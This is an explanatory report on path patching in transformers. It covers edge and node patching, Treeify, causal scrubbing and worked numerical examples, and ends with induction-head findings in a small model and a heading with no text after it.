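# Path patching and its gradient-based approximations in transformers

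## Background: the transformer as a graph of components

Path patching measures how much a language model's behaviour depends on one route between its internal components. A researcher replaces the value that travels along that route with the value it takes on a different input, leaves the rest of the computation alone, and records how much the output changes. The technique is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain what a neural network does from its internal computations. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) introduced path patching to find out how GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, picks the right name to end a sentence. Testing every route requires many runs of the model, so researchers often estimate the results from gradients instead. Both the exact method and the estimates treat the transformer, the type of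 network behind most current language models, as a graph.

### From tokens to logits

Text reaches a language model as a sequence of tokens: words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which for GPT-2 has about 50,000 entries. At each position the model produces one number per vocabulary entry, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model rates it as the next token. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

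$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Adding 1 to every logit leaves all the probabilities as they were, so only differences between logits carry meaning.

Between tokens and logits, the model works with vectors. An embedding table gives each token a vector (768 numbers long in GPT-2 small), to which the model adds information about the token's position. Twelve layers follow, each made of an attention layer and then an MLP layer. Neither kind overwrites the vector it receives. It computes a new vector and adds that to the old one, so each position carries a running sum, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own and every layer communicates through it. After layer $\ell$ it holds

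$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\mathrm{Attn}_k + \mathrm{MLP}_k\right)$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers so far. At the end, an unembedding matrix turns the final stream into logits.

Attention layers move information between positions. Each one consists of several heads working in parallel, twelve per layer in GPT-2 small. A head multiplies the stream $x_i$ at every position $i$ by three separate weight matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$, divided by the square root of the vectors' length, is a score. Softmax turns the scores for all positions up to $i$ into attention weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the head then writes

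$$\mathrm{out}_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j$$

into the stream at position $i$. Queries and keys therefore settle where a head takes information from, and values settle what it carries over. Most code stacks the results of all the heads in a layer and multiplies them by one large matrix. As Elhage and colleagues point out, this is mathematically the same as running each head alone and adding up the outputs, which is why a single head can count as a component in its own right.

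An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a longer vector, typically four times as long, applies a nonlinear function to each entry, and projects the result back down to the stream's size. In GPT-2, this function is nearly flat for very negative inputs and nearly a straight line for large positive ones.

One more operation stands between the stream and everything that reads from it. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(x)$, and applies a learned scale $\gamma$ and offset $\beta$:

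$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \bar{x}}{\sigma(x)} + \beta$$

All of this except the division by $\sigma(x)$ is a fixed linear map plus a constant, which researchers can fold into the neighbouring weight matrices. The division is harder to remove. Since $\sigma(x)$ depends on the whole stream, changing one component's output also rescales what a later component receives from all the others, usually by a little.

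Newer models have changed many of the parts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists Llama 3's attention, in which groups of heads share keys and values, and DeepSeek-V3's MLP layers, which consist of many alternative blocks. The survey still starts from the same running sum.

### Nodes and edges

Because the stream is a sum, the input to any component splits into separate contributions. Call each component a node: every attention head, every MLP layer, the embedding and the final output. Layer normalisation aside, the input to node $v$ is

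$$x_v = \sum_{u \text{ before } v} \mathrm{out}_u$$

and each term in the sum is an edge, a direct connection from an earlier node $u$ (the source) to one input of $v$ (the endpoint). Every node has an edge to every later one, however many layers lie between them, and the embedding even has an edge straight to the output. Heads in the same layer have no edges between them, since they run in parallel. A head can have three endpoints, because its query, key and value each start from the stream and a source may matter to one of them and not to the others. A path is a chain of edges from the model's input to its output. A circuit is a subset of the nodes and edges that is said to carry out some particular behaviour.

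For GPT-2 small this gives 158 nodes: the embedding, 144 heads, 12 MLP layers and the output. The first layer's heads have only the embedding as a source, and each later layer's heads have thirteen more sources than the previous layer's (twelve heads and an MLP). With three endpoints per head, the graph has 32,491 edges. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) rounds this to 32,000. Researchers choose which nodes to use, and finer graphs split MLP layers into single neurons or give each token position its own copy of every node.

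The code does not store these edges as separate objects. It keeps one vector per position and adds each new output to it, so a head in the eleventh layer receives the sum of 131 vectors rather than the individual vectors. The edges are still present in the weights, since multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", the linear map from the earlier layer's output to the later layer's input. To change a single edge, a researcher has to work out one source's share of the total and change it for one endpoint alone.

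### Two prompts and one number

Wang and colleagues studied a task called indirect object identification, which involves completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to" with the right name, here "Mary". They tested GPT-2 small on 100,000 such sentences, and it ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time.

To see which components are responsible, researchers compare this clean prompt with a corrupted prompt that differs in one key detail. Here the corrupted prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave the bag to", and the right answer becomes "John". A metric then reduces the model's output to a single number. The usual choice for this task is the logit difference,

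$$m = z_{\text{Mary}} - z_{\text{John}}$$

which equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two names' probabilities. GPT-2 small averages 3.56 in favour of the right name, and a difference of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. On the corrupted prompt $m$ is negative.

The logit difference has two advantages over the plain probability of "Mary". A head that raises the logits of all names equally does not change it, as Zhang and Nanda (2023) observe in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. It is also close to a linear function of the final residual stream, so each node's direct contribution adds to it. By contrast, adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) note in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. A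 weakness of the logit difference is that it is positive on one prompt and negative by a similar amount on the other, so an intervention that only breaks the model, leaving the two names with equal logits, will look like half of a complete switch.

The choice of corrupted prompt determines which components the comparison can detect. Both sentences above are in English, call for a name, and mention John and Mary in the same order. Components that handle these features behave the same way on both sentences, so swapping their values changes nothing. Wang and colleagues used three unrelated names in their corrupted sentences, which also removes the repetition of a name. Some earlier work instead added random noise to the embeddings, which Zhang and Nanda advise against when a second sentence is possible. On clean prompts, the heads that copy the answer to the output put 0.58 of their attention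 on the correct name. When the corruption was a real sentence, the pattern was the same but with the names' roles exchanged. With noise, the two names received 0.26 and 0.21 of the attention, which suggests that noise disrupts the mechanism as well as removing the information.

### Patching a node

Activation patching uses such a pair of prompts to test one node at a time, and it takes three runs. The researcher runs the model on the corrupted prompt and saves the node's output, then runs it on the clean prompt and records the metric. The third run uses the clean prompt again, but when the computation reaches the chosen node $u$, the saved value replaces its output and everything later proceeds from there. The effect of the patch is

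$$\Delta_u = m(\text{clean, with } \mathrm{out}_u \text{ from the corrupted run}) - m(\text{clean})$$

A large drop means that the node's clean value was necessary for this answer. The reverse experiment puts a clean value into the corrupted run to test whether that value alone restores the clean answer. Many papers call the first experiment noising and the second denoising.

The two can give opposite results. Suppose nodes A and B feed a node C, only C directly affects the output, and the corrupted prompt switches both A and B off.

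| How C combines its inputs | Corrupted value of A or B into the clean run | Clean value of A or B into the corrupted run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both (A AND B) | The answer breaks | Nothing changes |
| C needs either (A OR B) | Nothing changes | The answer returns |

In the AND case, corrupting A breaks the answer because B is not sufficient alone, and restoring only A fails because A is not sufficient alone either. In the OR case, B still produces the answer when A is corrupted, so neither node looks necessary, but restoring either one recovers the answer. Patching C works in both directions. Heimersheim and Nanda find both structures in real transformers, with AND where a later head depends on an earlier one and OR where backup heads duplicate each other's work. Patching one node at a time in only one direction will therefore find all three nodes in one case and only C in the other.

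*reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying the models that score answers during training, still uses this distinction, offering both directions and labelling them as tests of necessity and sufficiency. In this report, corrupted values go into the clean run unless the text says otherwise. Much of the literature does the opposite, including *Attribution Patching*, Nanda's essay setting out the gradient-based approximation. In either direction, "necessary" and "sufficient" apply only to the difference between the two prompts. A node that patching shows to be irrelevant to that difference may still be essential to recognising that the sentence calls for a name.

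### Gradients

Activation patching needs a separate run of the model for every node. Gradients approximate its results with less compute. For a single number $a$ inside the model, the slope $\partial m / \partial a$ is the change in the metric $m$ divided by a small change in $a$, with everything after $a$ allowed to respond. If the slope is 0.5, raising $a$ by 0.1 raises the metric by about 0.05. The gradient with respect to a vector is the list of these slopes, one for each entry.

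A forward pass is an ordinary run of the model from tokens to logits. A backward pass starts at the metric and works back towards the input, using the chain rule to multiply the slopes of successive operations. A single backward pass gives the slope of the metric with respect to every number in the network, so there is no need to nudge each number separately. According to Nanda, it takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. Developers use the same procedure in training to work out how to adjust a model's weights. In interpretability work the weights stay fixed, and the slopes of interest are those for the activations, the values that the model computes on a particular prompt. A slope is exact only for very small changes, but a patch can change an activation by a large amount.

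### What a node patch leaves open

Suppose a researcher patches a head in the ninth layer of GPT-2 small and the logit difference falls. The head adds its output to the residual stream, and 113 later endpoints read the altered sum: the queries, keys and values of 36 heads, four MLP layers and the final output. The head may have written the name directly into the output, or it may have changed the query of a head in the tenth layer, which then attended to the wrong name. The patch measures only the combined effect of all these routes.

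Heimersheim and Nanda describe two arrangements that node patching cannot distinguish. In one, node A affects the output only through node B. In the other, A affects the output directly, while B also reads from A and strengthens or weakens the signal. Patching either node changes the metric in both cases.

Node patching can also miss important components. When Zhang and Nanda patched the heads of GPT-2 small one at a time, using prompts corrupted by changing the second "John" to "Mary", they detected only one of the three main heads that copy the answer to the output. They concluded that finding the full circuit takes path patching and a good deal of manual inspection. The choice of corruption was partly responsible, since they found all three heads with nearly every variant they tried when they corrupted the first two names instead. But even a complete list of the important heads would not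 show which later components each head acts through to change the answer.

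## What path patching changes and what it holds fixed

Node patching changes a component's output for every later component. Edge patching sends the corrupted output to one chosen later component, while the others still receive the original. Path patching changes the input to chosen paths through the model and keeps the original input for all other paths, even those that share a node with the chosen ones.

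### A two-layer example

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain their method on a network with two layers, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its output to a running sum:

$$G(x) = f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$$

Suppose the first layer computes $f_0(x) = 2x$, which is linear, and the second computes $f_1(y) = y^2$, which is not. Every value is a single number, so the output can serve as the metric. Let the clean input be 1 and the corrupted input 0. On the clean input, $f_0$ outputs 2, $f_1$ receives $2 + 1 = 3$ and outputs 9, and the network outputs $9 + 2 + 1 = 12$. On the corrupted input, every value is 0.

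The graph has four nodes (the input, $f_0$, $f_1$ and the output) and six edges. Both $f_1$ and the output read from $f_0$, so there are three ways to corrupt what $f_0$ sends out.

| Patch | $f_1$ receives | Final sum | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 9 + 2 + 1 = 12 | |
| Node $f_0$ | 1 | 1 + 0 + 1 = 2 | −10 |
| Edge $f_0 \to f_1$ | 1 | 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 | −8 |
| Edge $f_0 \to$ output | 3 | 9 + 0 + 1 = 10 | −2 |

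The node patch shows only that $f_0$ has a large effect, but the edge patches show that most of this effect passes through $f_1$ and a small part goes directly to the output.

In a transformer, an edge patch works on the sum that an endpoint reads. If $S$ is the set of sources whose edges into $v$ the researcher patches, the endpoint receives

$$x_v = \sum_{u \notin S} \mathrm{out}_u + \sum_{u \in S} \mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}}$$

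where $\mathrm{out}_u$ is the source's output in the current run and $\mathrm{out}_u^{\text{corr}}$ its saved output from the corrupted run. For a single edge, this amounts to adding the difference between the source's corrupted and current outputs to what $v$ would have received. Layer normalisation comes after the sum, as part of $v$, and so acts on the patched total. The patch restricts only where the change enters. Once $v$ has computed a new output, all of $v$'s own readers receive it. Patching every edge that leaves a node is the same as patching the node.

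The effects of $f_0$'s two edges add up to the effect of the node because, in this example, the two routes meet only at the final sum. The effects of the two edges into $f_1$ do not add up. Corrupting the edge from the input to $f_1$ reduces what $f_1$ receives from 3 to 2, and the network outputs $4 + 2 + 1 = 7$, a change of −5. Corrupting $f_0 \to f_1$ gives −8, as before. These changes sum to −13, but corrupting both edges together gives $0 + 2 + 1 = 3$, a change of only −9. The difference comes from the square in $f_1$. In $(2 + 1)^2 = 4 + 4 + 1$, the middle term needs both inputs, so each patch alone removes it and adding the two effects counts it twice. Attention and MLP layers are also nonlinear, so the effects of edges patched one at a time need not add up to the effect of patching them together.

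### A copy of the input for every path

To patch paths, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues first rewrite the network as a tree. Their procedure, Treeify, looks for a value with more than one reader and copies it, along with everything that went into computing it, so that each reader has a copy to itself. It repeats this until no value has two readers. In the example, the sum $f_0(x) + x$ has two readers, $f_1$ and the output, and so needs two copies. Within each copy, the input has two readers, $f_0$ and the sum, and so needs copying again. The order of the copying makes no difference to the result:

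$$G_T(x_0, x_1, x_2, x_3) = f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

The tree now has four copies of the input, one for each path from input to output. The copy $x_3$ belongs to the path through both layers, $x_2$ to the path through $f_1$ alone, $x_1$ to the path through $f_0$ alone, and $x_0$ to the path that skips both. When all four copies are equal, the tree computes what the network computes. For the functions above, the tree's output is $(2x_3 + x_2)^2 + 2x_1 + x_0$, which is 12 when every copy is 1.

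Path patching sets some of the copies to the corrupted input and the rest to the clean one. Node and edge patching are special cases. A node patch corrupts every path that passes through the node, so patching $f_0$ sets $x_3$ and $x_1$ to 0, and the tree outputs 2. An edge patch corrupts every path that uses the edge. Patching $f_0 \to f_1$ sets only $x_3$ to 0, and the output is 4. Patching $f_0 \to$ output sets only $x_1$ to 0, and the output is 10. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) treats the residual stream, the graph of edges and the tree as equivalent descriptions of one transformer, each of which allows a more specific intervention than the last.

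The idea of an effect along a path comes from the study of causation in statistics. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) considers a drug that gives patients headaches, for which they take aspirin, which may itself affect the disease. The drug's direct effect on a patient is the change in outcome when the patient takes the drug but only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. The indirect effect is the change when the patient goes without the drug but takes as much aspirin as the drug would have led them to take. If a patient takes aspirin only when treated, and the drug works only with aspirin, the direct effect is zero. An edge patch can likewise miss an effect that appears only when something else changes too, because it holds everything else at the values from one run.

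Pearl extends this to a path-specific effect. The researcher chooses a subgraph of edges. In each variable's equation, the arguments that arrive along chosen edges respond to the new input, while all other arguments keep their values under the reference input. The effect is the resulting change in the outcome. For a neural network, the reference input is the clean prompt and the new input is the corrupted one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues equate the output of their patched tree with a deterministic version of Pearl's quantity. Their format is slightly more general because a researcher can pick any set of the tree's input copies, whereas a subgraph includes every path its edges can form.

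Pearl also derives an exact rule for combining direct and indirect effects in nonlinear systems. The total effect of a change equals its direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. In the example, the input corresponds to the drug, $f_0$ to the aspirin and $f_1$ to the outcome. Moving the input from 1 to 0 takes $f_1$'s output from 9 to 0, a total effect of −9. The direct effect is −5, because $f_1$ outputs 4 when only its direct input goes to 0. The indirect effect of the reverse change is 4, because restoring only $f_0$'s contribution in the corrupted run raises $f_1$'s output from 0 to 4. The rule therefore gives $-5 - 4 = -9$. The same edge has different effects in the two runs, since corrupting it in the clean run lowers $f_1$'s output by 8 and restoring it in the corrupted run raises the output by 4.

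### When edge patches are not enough

In the two-layer network, every path has an edge that no other path uses, so edge patches can do everything that path patches can. This is no longer true if we add a third layer, $f_2(z) = 2z$, that reads the sum of everything before it. On the clean input that sum is 12, so $f_2$ outputs 24 and the new network outputs $24 + 12 = 36$.

Suppose a researcher wants to corrupt the route $f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2$ but leave $f_0 \to f_1 \to$ output clean. For this, $f_2$ must receive the value that $f_1$ would compute with $f_0$ corrupted, which is $(0 + 1)^2 = 1$, while the output must receive $f_1$'s ordinary value of 9. In other words, $f_1$ has to run on two different inputs. The correct result is

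$$2(1 + 2 + 1) + 9 + 2 + 1 = 20$$

Corrupting the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ changes $f_1$ for both nodes that take it as input and gives 12. Corrupting $f_1 \to f_2$ inserts $f_1$'s value from the corrupted run and gives 18. That value is 0 because the direct input was also corrupted in that run. No set of edge patches from the corrupted run into the clean run performs the intended computation, because the clean run computes $f_1$ only once and the saved corrupted value is wrong.

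For a single path, the researcher can avoid this problem by running the model on the corrupted input and putting clean values on every edge except those along the path. This works because the value 9 is available from the clean run. Then $f_0$ outputs 0, and $f_1$ receives that 0 and the clean 1 and outputs 1. Next, $f_2$ receives this 1 with the clean 2 and 1, and outputs 8. The output node receives this 8 with the clean 9, 2 and 1, which gives 20, as required. Edge patching done this way matches path patching whenever each node needs at most one value besides its clean one.

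Some sets of paths fail even this condition. Suppose the researcher also corrupts the path from the input through $f_1$ straight to the output. Then $f_2$ must receive the value of $f_1$ computed with $f_0$ corrupted and the direct input clean, which is 1. The output must receive the value of $f_1$ computed with $f_0$ clean and the direct input corrupted, which is $(2 + 0)^2 = 4$. Neither value occurs in the clean or corrupted run, and a single run computes $f_1$ only once, so the researcher has to evaluate $f_1$ twice, as the tree does, to get the correct output of 15.

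In statistics, Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, prove that node interventions are a special case of edge interventions, which are a special case of path interventions. A path intervention reduces to an edge intervention only if it is "edge consistent", meaning that all paths starting with the same edge receive the same value. Patching the route $f_0 \to f_1 \to f_2$ is not edge consistent, because the edge $f_0 \to f_1$ has to carry a corrupted value on the way to $f_2$ and a clean one on the way to the output. A variable in $f_1$'s position is called a "recanting witness" because it has to respond to different versions of the input along the two routes.

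In medicine, such effects usually cannot be measured. Nobody can observe how the same patient responds both with and without a treatment, and Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen show that population data cannot in general determine these effects either, even under strong assumptions about independence, though linear models with normally distributed errors are an exception. Researchers can compute the effects in a neural network because the network is deterministic, its clean values are stored, and it can be rerun on any mixture of inputs.

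The number of paths in a network limits path patching. In a chain of $L$ layers, a path can pass through each layer or skip it, so there are $2^L$ paths but only $(L+1)(L+2)/2$ edges. Paths first outnumber edges at four layers, where there are 16 paths and 15 edges. If each of GPT-2 small's 24 attention and MLP layers counts as a single node, there are 325 edges and $2^{24}$ paths, or about 16.8 million. Splitting attention into heads with separate query, key and value inputs gives the 32,491 edges counted earlier. A path then has 37 options at each attention layer (skip it, or enter one of 12 heads through one of three inputs) and two at each MLP layer, so there are $74^{12}$ paths, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$.

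Miller and colleagues left tree-based experiments out of their study because the tree's exponential growth often makes them impractical. Testing every path separately is infeasible for any model of practical size, but software can test one chosen set of paths without building the whole tree. Many copies of a node receive the same inputs, so the software that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues released computes each repeated term once and stores it. The amount of computation depends on how many different versions of each node the chosen set requires.

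### The original procedure

Wang and colleagues were looking for attention heads that affect the output, or another head, without going through any further heads. Their procedure takes a clean prompt, a corrupted prompt, one sender head and a set of receivers. A receiver is either the query, key or value input of some head or the final state of the residual stream. The procedure takes four forward passes:

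1. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save all activations.
2. Run it on the clean prompt and save all activations.
3. Run it on the clean prompt again, with the sender's output replaced by its corrupted value and every other head's output frozen at its clean value. Let the MLP layers and layer normalisations recompute. Record what each receiver would get in this run.
4. Run it on the clean prompt a last time, replace only the receivers with the recorded values, and let everything after them respond as usual. Read off the logit difference.

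The drop from the ordinary clean run to the fourth run measures how important the connection from sender to receivers is. Wang and colleagues averaged this drop over more than 200 pairs of prompts.

In the third run, the frozen heads block every route from the sender to a receiver that passes through another head. In the fourth, the altered receivers can affect the output by any route, including through later heads. For example, if the receivers are the queries of the heads that copy the name to the output, the fourth run shows how the answer changes when those heads attend using the altered queries. When the receiver is the final residual stream, only the last normalisation and the unembedding come after it.

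In the third run, the sender's change reaches the receiver by more than one route, because the MLP layers between them are not frozen. Besides reaching the receiver directly, the change alters the input of each intervening MLP layer, whose altered output then feeds into later MLP layers and the receiver. A head in the eighth layer and a receiver in the tenth have two MLP layers between them, which makes four routes: one direct, one through each MLP layer, and one through both. Between a head in the first layer and the final residual stream there are twelve MLP layers, and so 4,096 routes. What Wang and colleagues call the sender's direct effect includes all of these routes.

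In the two-layer network, let $f_0$ be the sender and the output the receiver. If $f_1$ is another attention head, the procedure freezes it at 9 and the patched network outputs 10, the same result as patching the edge $f_0 \to$ output. If $f_1$ is an MLP layer, it recomputes and the patched network outputs 2, the same result as patching the whole node. The network's arithmetic is identical in both cases, but the effect attributed to the direct connection is −2 when $f_1$ is an attention head and −10 when it is an MLP layer.

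Wang and colleagues chose this arrangement because they wanted to explain the attention heads, and they did not intervene on MLP layers in any of their circuit experiments. Their preliminary tests suggest that this was reasonable but incomplete. Removing any single MLP layer except the first left GPT-2 small able to do the task, but removing all the MLP layers after the first made it fail. The MLP layers therefore contribute as a group, and the head-to-head measurements include part of that contribution without identifying it.

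The procedure also ignores influences among the receivers. It records each receiver's new input with all the other heads frozen, so if one receiver feeds into another, the second's recorded input does not reflect the change in the first. This makes no difference for a single receiver or for receivers in the same layer. But some of the heads that copy names depend on earlier heads of the same kind. To include those interactions, Wang and colleagues patched the outputs of a group of heads and recomputed everything afterwards.

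An edge patch is simpler because it needs no equivalent of the third run. The endpoint's new input is its old input plus the difference between two saved outputs. If the patch is allowed to change the outputs of MLP layers along the way, those layers must be run to compute the receiver's input.

Researchers use the name "path patching" for all of these interventions. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey, defines it as an intervention on a specific path that leaves the rest of the network untouched, which is broad enough to cover most uses. Heimersheim and Nanda apply the name to patches that affect only a single target component, called edge patches here. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use it for patches on any set of complete paths from input to output. *APP* (2025), a paper on finding circuits faster, lists studies from 2020 and 2021 among the uses of path patching, but Goldowsky-Dill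 and colleagues describe the interventions in those studies as patches on nodes. Other names vary too. Conmy and colleagues use "activation patching" for overwriting either a node or an edge, and Miller and colleagues call paths "branches". When interpreting a published result, it is safer to check which components the researchers froze and which they recomputed than to rely on the name.

### Testing a set of paths

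The experiments described so far corrupt a connection that may be important and look for a change in the output. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues instead test a claim by listing all the paths that are supposed to matter, corrupting every other path at once, and checking that the output stays the same.

They write a hypothesis as a tuple $H = (\mathcal{G}, \delta, P, D)$. Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the graph that represents the model, $\delta$ measures how much two outputs differ, $P$ is the set of important paths, and $D$ is a distribution over pairs $(x_r, x_c)$ of a reference input and a counterfactual input, the counterparts of the clean and corrupted prompts. The patched network is

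$$G_H(x_r, x_c) = G_T(x_1, \dots, x_N), \qquad x_i = \begin{cases} x_r & \text{if path } i \text{ is in } P \\ x_c & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and the average unexplained effect is the expected difference between the original output and the patched one:

$$\mathrm{AUE}(H) = \mathbb{E}_{(x_r, x_c) \sim D}\left[\delta\big(G(x_r),\, G_H(x_r, x_c)\big)\right]$$

If the hypothesis is exactly right, this is zero. To give the number a scale, they divide it by the average total effect (ATE), which is the expected difference when every path is corrupted, $\mathbb{E}[\delta(G(x_r), G(x_c))]$. The proportion explained is then

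$$\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{AUE}(H)}{\mathrm{ATE}(H)}\right) \times 100\%$$

For the two-layer network, with the absolute difference as $\delta$ and the single pair $(1, 0)$ as the distribution, the total effect is 12.

| Paths kept clean | Patched output | Unexplained effect | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 12 | 0% |
| Only the path through both layers | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| All except the path through both layers | 4 | 8 | 33% |
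| Both paths through $f_0$ | 6 | 6 | 50% |
| Both paths through $f_1$ | 9 | 3 | 75% |
| All | 12 | 0 | 100% |

The path through both layers explains a third of the behaviour, and all the other paths together explain another third. The remaining third is the cross term of the square, which appears only when both of $f_1$'s inputs are clean. A low score for a set of paths can therefore mean either that the set is unimportant or that it depends on something outside it.

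The proportion explained can be negative. If the corrupted input is −1 instead of 0, the corrupted network outputs $9 - 2 - 1 = 6$, because squaring removes the sign, so the total effect is 6. Corrupting only the path through both layers gives $(-2 + 1)^2 + 2 + 1 = 4$, which is 8 away from the clean output, for a score of −33%. The patch gives $f_1$ a combination of inputs that neither run produces, and the result is further from the clean output than the fully corrupted output is.

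All the corrupted paths receive the same counterfactual input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues defend this choice with two small examples. In the first, three components compute the same function and a later node averages their outputs. A shared counterfactual input keeps the average at a value the network could produce in normal use, while three different inputs could give one it might never produce. In the second, one component writes roughly $-x$ into the residual stream, cancelling the $x$ already there. Corrupting either path alone changes the output a great deal. The two paths together contribute almost nothing, but the test shows this only if both receive the same input. Sharing the input also means that an unimportant node still tests as unimportant when a researcher splits it into smaller parts.

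A score near 100% is an average, so it can hide a mechanism that matters on only a few inputs. The maximum unexplained effect is more informative in that case. Errors can also cancel if a researcher averages the outputs before comparing them, so that a patched model that does too well on some prompts and too badly on others looks accurate. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the measure Wang and colleagues used to evaluate their circuit has this weakness. When the metric is the model's loss, the total effect can be so large that almost any hypothesis scores well, because a model that is confidently right on the reference input will be confidently wrong when it receives a different one. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest comparing with the loss of a uniform guess in such cases.

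The measure also tests whether a set of paths is sufficient, not whether it is complete. Suppose a behaviour depends on a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes most of the voters has an unexplained effect of zero, even though the components outside the set also vote. A researcher who took the set for the whole mechanism would be surprised when the behaviour survived the loss of some of the set's components.

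The tree expansion comes from a more demanding test. In *Causal Scrubbing*, published in 2022 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, a hypothesis has to state what the important parts of the model compute as well as where they are. The hypothesis consists of the model's graph, a second graph that a person can interpret, and a mapping from the nodes of the second graph to those of the first. In one example, a component A is supposed to check whether the first of three numbers is greater than 3. If that is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), since both first numbers pass the check. The algorithm works back from the output and makes random swaps of this kind wherever the hypothesis permits them. It also replaces each node's unimportant inputs with values from a random example, drawing a new example for each node.

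Path patching keeps only one part of causal scrubbing, the replacement of unimportant inputs. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues describe it as the special case in which the hypothesis does not specify which inputs a node treats as equivalent. The important paths keep the reference input, so each test needs only two inputs, while causal scrubbing usually needs many, but the test is weaker. If A actually checked whether the first number was greater than 4, the swap between (5, 6, 7) and (8, 0, 4) would not reveal the mistake. Causal scrubbing could reveal it with another swap, between inputs that begin with 4 and 5. No path patching experiment could reveal it, because path patching hypotheses specify only which paths carry the information, not what A does with it.

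## What exact path patching has found, and its cost

Researchers have used path patching to test how a small transformer repeats earlier text and to trace how GPT-2 small chooses between two names. In both cases they tested a manageable number of paths that they had reason to think mattered. Searching every path in a model takes far more computation, and much of the later work on exact patching has tried to reduce it.

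### Induction heads

Induction is a language model's ability to continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Given only the token "N", GPT-2 predicts common continuations such as "athan" or "ancy". After "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", it gives "athan" a much higher probability.

Elhage and colleagues had explained this with two attention heads. Suppose token B follows token A, and A later appears again. In an early layer, a "previous token head" writes at B's position that the token before it was A. In a later layer, an "induction head" at the second A has a query that matches this information in B's key. The induction head therefore attends to B and copies it to the output through its value.

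Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues measured how much of the two-head explanation holds in a model with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLP layers. They ran the model on the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web pages from OpenWebText that it had not seen in training. From the attention patterns, they identified head 0.0 as a previous token head and heads 1.5 and 1.6 as induction heads. (The first number is the layer and the second is the head, both counted from zero.) Their metric was the loss on each token, which is low when the model gives a high probability to the correct next token.

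Corrupting every path through the two induction heads with values from another random text changed the loss by 0.702 per token on average. The proportion explained is calculated using this baseline instead of the total effect, so the scores cover only the paths through these two heads.

According to the textbook explanation, an induction head's value should depend only on token B and its query only on the second A, both read directly from the embedding. Its key should depend only on the output of the previous-token head. Tested one at a time, these restrictions preserved 64.1%, 48.7% and 53.3% of the effect, respectively. Together they preserved 28.2%, so Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues added paths in three rounds.

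| Version | What the induction heads may read | Proportion explained |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook | B and the second A directly; the previous token head's output | 28.2% |
| Same position | Also these tokens as processed by any first-layer head | 48.6% |
| Longer match | Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 55.2% |
| Repetition | Also B itself, for the keys of head 1.5 | 73.5% |

The first round was based on the observation that several first-layer heads attend from a position to itself. Such a head adds a transformed copy of the token to the residual stream, and an induction head can read that copy as well as the original. Allowing this raised the value's score from 64.1% to 86.2% and the query's from 48.7% to 72.6%. The key's score hardly improved, which suggested that the key needs information from further back than the token before B.

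Another first-layer head, 0.6, does attend to several recent tokens, so the model could be matching longer sequences. B would then become more likely when the last two or three tokens all match those that preceded it the first time. The shortest window that worked well was three tokens.

To find what was still missing, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues looked at how the loss changed on individual tokens. One text, about a jazz musician, mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival. After the second "Newport", the original model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. Corrupting the unlisted paths through head 1.5 weakened induction, so the patched model had a lower loss on "Jazz" but a higher loss on repeated words such as "Newport".

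They concluded that head 1.5 does two jobs. Besides induction, it makes any token that has already appeared more likely to appear again, whatever came before it, a habit they call "parroting". For this, the head's key has to contain the token it will copy, and the earlier versions had corrupted that information. On tokens where induction helps, the third version had explained about 76% of the effect, compared with 46% on uncommon tokens that were merely repeats. (These two percentages follow from the published errors, which appear to be for head 1.5 alone.)

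The textbook mechanism is present in this model, but it is a poor summary of what the two heads do on ordinary text. Even the final version leaves more than a quarter of their effect unexplained. In each round, someone had to inspect attention patterns or individual errors and guess the new paths, because the test could not identify them by itself.

### Names and numbers in GPT-2

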